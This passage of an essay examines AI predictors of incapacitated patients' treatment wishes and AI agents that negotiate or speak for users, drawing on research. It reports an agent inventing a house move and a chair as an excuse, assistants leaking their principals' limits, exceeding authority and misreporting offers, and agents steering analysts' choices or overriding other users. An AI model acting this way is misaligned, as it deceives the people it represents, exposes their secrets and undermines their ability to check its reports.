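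These studies compare closeness and a shared life with statistics, but they don't test whether feelings are needed, because both the surrogates and the people who answered the surveys had them. Many of the respondents presumably imagined lying in a coma and disliked the idea. A rule can use their judgements without feeling anything, and on these questions it predicted patients' wishes as well as relatives did. A surrogate who has loved someone for forty years doesn't reliably know which treatments that person would want, though she may have many other advantages.

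### Preferences that change

Surrogates' scores, like those of digital twins, have to be judged against how consistently people repeat their own answers. If patients repeated 80% of their answers, surrogates' score of 68% would be 85% of that benchmark, which is fairly good. If patients repeated 95%, it would be only 72% of the benchmark. Meier and colleagues questioned each couple once, so they couldn't measure how stable people's wishes are.

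They suggest that some people's wishes are inconsistent, because many participants rejected life-prolonging treatment but wanted resuscitation. These answers don't necessarily conflict, since the resuscitation question was about a cardiac arrest in the person's current health, while the treatment question was about being incapacitated with little hope of recovery. Ana could sensibly want doctors to restart her heart today but not after a year in a coma.

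Ana might also really change her mind, perhaps after a friend's death or after weeks on the ventilator, since patients often rate their lives more highly than healthy people expect. Earp and colleagues report the objection that patients are poor predictors of what they will want. They answer that this would count against advance directives as well as software. They are right, and neither can remove the problem. But a surrogate can ask how recently Ana expressed a wish, and whether she knew then what she would know now.

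Some philosophers think that illness can change a patient so much that her earlier wishes no longer have authority over her. Broström describes the argument that someone with advanced dementia is not the same person who signed the directive, so following it isn't self-determination. This argument matters most when the patient seems content with a life she once said she would refuse. If Ana is unconscious, she has no present wishes that could conflict with her earlier ones.

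Earp and colleagues suggest studying patients who are close to losing capacity. Researchers could record their preferences shortly beforehand, compare them with predictions made from older information, and, if the patients recover, ask them again. The study would test the predictions and show how often patients' answers change.

### A model of one patient

A predictor that relies on what most people want will be wrong about someone unusual. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* describes a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A population model might predict that most women like her would refuse tube feeding, even if her own writing suggests that she would accept it. The paper therefore proposes a *personalised patient preference predictor*, or P4, built from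 information about her.

For Ana, the first step would be to collect her emails, medical records and perhaps transcripts of conversations with her doctors, with her permission or her surrogate's. Before losing capacity, she could also answer questions about imaginary treatments, or play a game that makes her trade a longer life against comfort or independence. If she hadn't done this, her sister could answer questions about her instead. Engineers would then fine-tune a language model on all this text, perhaps with extra passes over the medical material to give it more weight than her shopping history.

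When Ana needed treatment, someone would describe her condition to the model and ask what she would want. It would predict her choice, how sure she would be of it, and how she would want others to make the decision, including how much to involve her family. Her surrogate would consider these predictions along with everything else the surrogate knew, and then decide with the doctors.

No one had tested a P4 on real patients as of April 2026, when Earp and colleagues wrote that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. The Swiss predictor comes closest, but it used a different method, and its developers tested it on survey participants, not incapacitated patients. The developers include Starke and Jox, who had earlier doubted that a P4 could understand a patient's reasons.

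Earp and colleagues also rely on the study that built digital twins from two-hour interviews. They suggest that its accuracy of about 85% would be much better than that of most surrogates. But that figure is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers, while the surrogates' 68% is the raw rate of agreement. The questions were also about social attitudes, so the study doesn't show how a P4 would compare with Ana's sister.

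Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that P4s wouldn't be worth using even if they were more accurate. In her example, Alice is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. Suppose Alice had recently told a close friend in a long, serious exchange that she could imagine nothing worse than such a life. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but her family would learn more from reading the exchange itself. Fine-tuning doesn't preserve when she said it, to whom, or whether she was joking. If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce an answer, based on general patterns in its training. Her family may mistake this for knowledge of Alice, especially if it sounds like her.

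Marchegiani thinks real records will often conflict. Alice belonged for years to a church that forbids withdrawing life support, and she repeated its teaching in many messages. More recently, she told a friend that she had doubts, but she hid them from her family. A model that learns from how often she expressed each view will tend to repeat the older one. Her family could easily make the same mistake, since she told them only the older view.

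Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. It would find relevant messages, quote them exactly with their dates and sources, and sort them into those for and against treatment. The family and doctors would then interpret them. She accepts that this exposes more of the private lives of the patient and the people the patient wrote to than a prediction alone would.

Her dilemma depends on what counts as relevant evidence. She means statements that directly express the patient's beliefs or values, but much of what people know about one another is less direct. Suppose Ana once stopped taking a drug that eased her pain because it made her drowsy. She hated needing her neighbours' help when she broke her hip, and later wrote that she was glad her husband had lived through one last difficult winter. None of this is about ventilators, but together it may support a judgement about how she would weigh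 alertness, dependence and time. A model might help make that judgement even though no single message contains the answer.

A search tool can't avoid interpretation either. In Marchegiani's sample results, signing up as an organ donor counts as evidence against life-sustaining treatment, and calling faith "a big part of who I am" counts as evidence for it. Both are guesses about what the patient meant. The tool's advantage is that the family can see the message and reject the guess.

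The defence by Earp and colleagues appeared a month before Marchegiani's paper, but it partly answers her. They imagine a P4 that supports its prediction by citing an email in which the patient said he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. This resembles her search tool, and one system could both search and predict. It could show the family the messages, suggest what the patient would have wanted based on them, and indicate when it has found nothing useful. It would need to link to the original messages, because a language model can also invent a reason. Earp and colleagues accept that small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's answer, which is another reason not to rely on the prediction alone.

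They think it doesn't matter much whether a P4 understands the patient's reasons. They say it probably can't if understanding requires a subjective sense of how things fit together, but they want it only to supply information, as a relative can report a patient's wishes without knowing her reasons. The case for requiring experience is weak for this limited job. But if no message settles the question, someone has to weigh the clues, and nobody has yet tested whether a P4 would do that better than a relative.

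### A correct prediction is not a choice

Even a perfect prediction that Ana would refuse the ventilator would not be a refusal by Ana. Marchegiani describes a dispute between Earp and colleagues and the philosopher Annoni over whether this matters. Annoni holds that respecting a patient's autonomy means following preferences the patient expressed through an act of self-determination. Earp and colleagues agree that autonomy involves more than getting what one wants, but think that using a patient's words and past behaviour to predict her choice still respects her autonomy to some degree.

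Broström's broader objection applies to relatives as well as machines. Most ethicists defend substituted judgement as a way to extend the patient's self-determination. But making choices lets people develop their judgement, enjoy running their own lives and take responsibility for what they do, and an unconscious Ana gets none of these benefits even when her sister guesses correctly. Broström also rejects the argument that people are the best judges of their own interests. That argument still seems to have some force, because what Ana would have chosen is evidence of what is good for her. But it supports using predictions as a guide to her welfare, not as a substitute for her consent.

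Broström suggests that substituted judgement expresses respect. A surrogate who tries to see the decision from the patient's perspective accepts that her own outlook has no special standing. On this view, she doesn't harm the patient merely by getting the answer wrong, as long as she sincerely tried to get it right. That is hard to accept if the mistake means a year on a ventilator that Ana would have refused. But Broström does draw attention to respect, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. If respect is an attitude, a predictor without attitudes can't show it, though a sister who uses the predictor carefully can.

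The objection is weaker if the patient asked for the prediction. Ana told her system to advise the doctors, so consulting it carries out a choice she made, even though she didn't choose its answer. While she is well, she could also have a P4 draft an advance directive for her to correct and approve, a proposal Earp and colleagues report. The directive is her decision if she thinks about the draft before signing it, but it is little better than a guess if she signs without reading it.

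Critics of the P4 ask why anyone should build it when people could write directives instead. Its proponents reply that too few people write them, despite decades of encouragement. They also cite a review by Morrison and colleagues, which found no evidence that planning ahead influenced decisions at the end of life or made care more likely to match patients' goals. A better directive will help Ana only if her doctors find, understand and follow it.

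### Surrogates who want help but not a replacement

Deciding for a relative can be traumatic. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which a third of relatives who made decisions in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Among those who made end-of-life decisions, nearly 82% did. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for someone else and asked them about a tool that would predict a patient's preferences using data from similar patients.

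Twenty-one participants supported using a predictive algorithm if it made surrogates more accurate. Some saw it as a starting point for thinking about the decision, and one woman, who was deciding for her husband of more than sixty years, said it might reassure people that "you're not alone in this mess". Others thought they didn't need it themselves but recommended it for surrogates who didn't know the patient's wishes. Some opponents believed a surrogate should choose what was medically best, and one feared that an algorithm would discriminate. Several participants worried that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care.

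Twenty-four of the 26 said the surrogate should decide whether and how to use the predictor, because the surrogate has the responsibility. Patients may disagree. In a survey of 1,169 people described in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025), 78.9% wanted a predictor to be part of the process if an accident left them unable to decide. Howard and colleagues add that most patients care more about getting the treatment they would have chosen than about sparing their families stress.

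Ana could therefore want her sister to follow the system's prediction while her sister intends to follow her own judgement. Howard and colleagues recommend that patients and surrogates discuss how the surrogate will decide, as well as which treatments the patient wants. If they can't agree, the patient may want to appoint someone else.

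## Assistants that bargain and speak for their users

While Ana is well, her assistant can ask her what she wants, which the surrogate of an unconscious patient cannot do. In everyday delegated work, the assistant therefore repeatedly finds out what she wants, acts on it, tells her what it did, and changes course if she objects. Companies already sell assistants for some of this work. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) mentions Pine AI, which disputes bills by phone for its users, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses about prices and availability.

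### What each step of the loop adds

An assistant that never asks Ana what she wants can only do what suits most people. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, measured how much asking helps. They had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, write instructions for an AI agent, and then choose from 13 new pairs. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, predicted 65% of the new choices with no information about the participants. It predicted 71% from their written instructions and 74% from their earlier choices. Two suitable earlier choices worked as well as the instructions. People seem to have been poor at describing their own preferences. When the model wrote the instructions from a person's 13 earlier choices, the agent that followed them predicted 73% of the new ones.

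Instructions also leave things out. In Ellis and Huang's example, a traveller asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover.

Many people would rather have an assistant that advises them than one that acts for them. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, with an AI adviser, coach or delegate available in each game. The adviser was the favourite of 44% and the delegate of only 19%. But the groups' combined gains rose significantly only when they could use the delegate, because in the other games people altered or ignored good proposals from the AI. Combined gains don't measure how faithfully an assistant serves its user, though, since a user may prefer to turn down a profitable trade if she dislikes the terms.

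If the assistant doesn't report back, Ana can't object to a sale or improve her instructions before the next one. But a complete report may be too long to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. A busy user will read summaries instead, and if a summary mentions the student's offer for the piano but leaves out the school's, the assistant has largely made the decision for Ana.

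Without correction, the assistant repeats its mistakes and keeps following wishes that Ana has dropped. But giving her the chance to object may not be enough. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with an AI coding agent that the researchers had randomly assigned to favour a particular option. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Since the assignment was random, the analysts' own judgement can't explain such high agreement. So if Ana approves a sale that her assistant recommended, the recommendation may have strongly influenced her approval.

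### A market without consultation

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which agents bought and sold goods for 69 employees in San Francisco who had volunteered. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Their answers went into the agents' instructions. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals with one another on the company's messaging system. They did not consult the employees during trading, and nobody could step in once it began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

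The same people took part in four parallel markets. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The researchers could therefore compare what the same item sold for when different models handled it. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants rated the results of all four before they learned which one it was or how the markets differed.

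Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12, so these differences are about a fifth of the price of a typical item. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each.

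The participants' instructions about bargaining made much less difference. Those who told their agents to haggle aggressively did not get clearly better deals once the researchers accounted for their higher asking prices. Anthropic doubts that the agents were ignoring instructions. One agent, for example, followed a participant's request to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck.

### Why a satisfied user is weak evidence

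Participants rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), so 4 meant an even deal. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Participants were slightly more satisfied with the deals by Opus, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result.

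Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, but the rankings only weakly support this. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the Opus result for the preference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. We might see a split of 17 to 11 whether people couldn't tell the difference at all or could tell it fairly often.

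Participants may also have cared about things other than price. One volunteer wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". If his agent sold a colleague something for three dollars less, that would count as a failure in a comparison of prices, even though the agent did what he asked. Others may have ranked the markets by whether they got a book they wanted. For these people, a lower price doesn't mean that the agent was less faithful.

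Still, the experiment gives a good reason not to rely on satisfaction alone. Suppose Ana's assistant sells her piano to a student for £2,000, when a better assistant would have got £2,400 from the same student. Ana is pleased because £2,000 is a reasonable price, and she can't tell from the sale that she could have had another £400. She will also see only one result, while the employees in the experiment saw four sets.

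Ellis and Huang found a similar problem when they asked people to choose which agent should act for them, one given their instructions or one given their past choices. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not clearly better than guessing.

We would learn more from a complaint by Ana than from her approval. If she is angry that the piano went to a hotel, the assistant has probably missed something she values. Her approval may mean that it served her well, or she may be unable to see how it failed her. To judge the price, she would need a comparison, such as an independent valuation.

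### A snowboard and an imaginary chair

When the employees met to exchange their goods, one of them found that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste very well, but it didn't know what he had at home. Even a human friend who had snowboarded for years could have made the same mistake, given the same ten-minute briefing and no chance to call him.

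People who love snowboarding tend to have a snowboard. A person who has owned things would realise this, but it is common knowledge that a system can also learn from text. The agent may have reasoned badly by treating something he liked as something he didn't have. Neither missing that fact nor making this mistake has much to do with feeling, and a single question would have fixed both.

The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), also suggests that the agents lacked information about their users. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for another book. They also ranked ten books so researchers could check how well the agents knew their tastes. The agents put 61% of the pairs of books in the same order as their users did, compared with 50% by guessing. The company attributes the market's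 shortcomings mostly to what the agents didn't know about people, not to how they traded.

In the other Project Deal incident, one employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, and a colleague's agent was slow to settle the arrangements. The colleague's agent made up an explanation, saying that life had been busy because of "moving into my new place", and also invented a chair that had become a talking point.

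The agent's lack of a home can only partly explain why it invented a life, since plenty of people who have homes also make up excuses for a late reply. A system that lacks a life also doesn't have to invent one. Another participant told her agent to buy itself a present for under $5. It offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and explained that the gift was for itself, Claude. The same family of models could evidently speak as an AI when a user invited it to.

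The agent may have made up a story partly because it lacked information. If it had known a true story about its user's week, it might have told that instead. But it could also have given no reason at all.

Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the role of a human chatting online, and this explanation fits best. Language models learn to write messages from people's messages, in which someone who replies late often apologises and says what has been going on. Researchers could test the explanation by rerunning such exchanges after telling the agents to identify themselves as AI and to state nothing about their users that isn't in their notes. If the agents stopped making things up, role-play would be the likely cause, because the instruction would have changed their role without giving them any experiences.

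The dog got its day out and nobody was hurt, but the colleague was now on record as having moved house. The same habit could do real damage in a letter to an insurer.

### Doubles that speak for people at work

Some executives now let software speak in their name every day. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes how Jeremy Allaire, who runs the cryptocurrency company Circle, trained an AI agent on his interviews, public writing and internal messages. He first used it to help with drafts. Impressed by how well it captured his thinking, he opened it to his more than 1,000 employees, who can talk to it before bringing something to him.

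At Wasabi, a cloud storage company, the marketing chief "presented" to a board meeting through a video of his avatar, and another executive's avatar addressed the Tokyo sales team in Japanese. If the executives approved the words beforehand, these avatars are close to Ludwig's spokesperson, who delivers a message that someone else has decided on. The main check is then whether the words are right, including the Japanese ones. But Allaire's double has to compose its own answers. An employee might ask it whether her project will survive the next budget. Allaire may never have written about that, and the double could still give an answer that sounds like his.

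Allaire's good opinion of the double is a form of user satisfaction and has the same weakness. He can judge the drafts he reads, but he is unlikely to read hundreds of conversations with his staff. An employee who drops an idea because the double disliked it may never tell him, so he wouldn't know there was anything to correct. Logging the conversations helps only if someone reads them, so he could have a random sample of the double's answers checked each week. He could also tell employees which questions the double may not settle.

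Job seekers may soon face the same problem. *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin to the first interview* (Stoller, 2026) describes TwinCafe, a platform that uses a candidate's CV, LinkedIn profile and work samples to build an AI twin for recruiters to question. Its founder, Ashutosh Garg, says a twin can "fill in the blanks" in someone's history, such as a career break. That is useful if the candidate has supplied the reason, but if she hasn't, a model that invents details, as in the case of the imaginary chair, might invent a reason for her. Garg also imagines recruiters sending their own agents to question the twins, in which case no human would have to hear the answer.

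People may not want even a perfectly accurate double. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered students meetings with his double because he has limited office hours. He said it didn't go well because "they actually want to meet me". Ana's friends might feel the same about her letters.

### Keeping faith with the user under pressure

A buyer or landlord has a reason to deceive the double that people it deals with at work usually lack. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested how assistants deal with such people in 1,764 simulated negotiations over things like refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. In each one, a simulated principal sets terms that the assistant may accept on its own and a limit it must never go beyond. The assistant has to ask the principal about offers in between. In 30% of the situations, the principal tightens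 the limit partway through. An assistant counts as faithful if it makes a permitted deal where one exists and walks away where none does, without exceeding its authority or revealing the principal's secrets.

On the 1,435 negotiations that Liu kept for the final test, the 17 models were faithful in between 6% and 75% of cases. Of the agreements they reached, 48% broke at least one duty. Nearly all the models revealed the principal's limit more often than they broke it. One client got a $145 credit from an internet provider after her assistant told the company that she would settle for $165 but would complain to the authorities if she couldn't get at least $145.

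The assistants also sometimes failed to follow corrections. After the principal tightened the limit, 13% of the agreements satisfied only the old one. Some assistants also misreported offers, asking the principal to approve an amount that the other side had never offered.

These models were mostly small ones that anyone can download, and Liu ran them with little or no reasoning before each reply, so the strongest commercial models may do much better. But *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports similar problems with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. It also changed its financial advice in response to made-up endorsements and false urgency, although it had information about how much cash the user needed to keep available.

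Training is a more direct explanation than indifference for why an assistant gives away Ana's secrets. Developers train models to be honest and helpful, but *Loyal Agents* points out that an honest answer can help the landlord and harm the tenant. The paper proposes training agents against a simulated opponent that tries to infer the user's secrets from what the agents write.

Liu also tested a program that followed fixed rules, such as never stating the limit and always asking before it accepted an offer in the middle range. It was faithful in 92% of cases, though Liu wrote it knowing how the scenarios worked, which gave it an advantage over the models. Hardly anyone would credit such a program with feelings, so a stand-in can fulfill these duties without them. The test doesn't show whether a stand-in without feelings could notice a threat to Ana that no rule covered.

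Serving one user well can also harm a group. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave leading models everyday tasks in which simulated users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about them. Requiring agents to read their messages before placing a food order saved some orders that would have failed. If Ana is buying a present with three friends, she probably cares what they want, so an agent may let her down by pushing through her choice over theirs.

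Before researchers can test whether an AI votes faithfully for someone, they have to decide what faithfulness means. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) observes that researchers usually score AI representatives by how well they match people's stated preferences, which treats the AIs as delegates. The paper argues for also considering trustees, which act on their own judgment of people's interests and are much harder to test. If Ana's assistant votes for a tax she opposes, someone can always say that it understood her interests better than she did. If the assistant had to give a good explanation, as Pitkin demands, Ana would at least have something to dispute.

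### When the user cannot check the result

Ana can correct a wrongly declined invitation afterwards, but she has to catch a mistake about the piano before the sale. She should see the rejected offers as well as the recommended one.

People seem to want something like this arrangement. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults on 45 everyday uses of AI agents. Many were happy for an agent to do much of the work as long as they stayed involved, could oversee it or had the final say. They wanted less automation where they thought it would make an activity less fulfilling. Ana might therefore write to her oldest friends herself even if the assistant never makes a mistake.

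Delegation isn't always safe when the stakes are low, because small losses can add up unnoticed. An assistant that overpays by $2.45 on each of 100 purchases costs its user $245, even though she may be content with every purchase. But she can have someone check a few purchases at random and can change assistants.

In the ventilator case, Ana can't review the result or change assistants afterwards, so she has to check the assistant now. She could correct its advice for several imagined situations, as she could a draft directive, but this would cover only situations that someone had thought of. If another one arose, her sister would have to review the advice, and might simply follow it, as the analysts usually followed their agent. It could help if her sister wrote down what she thought Ana would want before seeing the assistant's recommendation.
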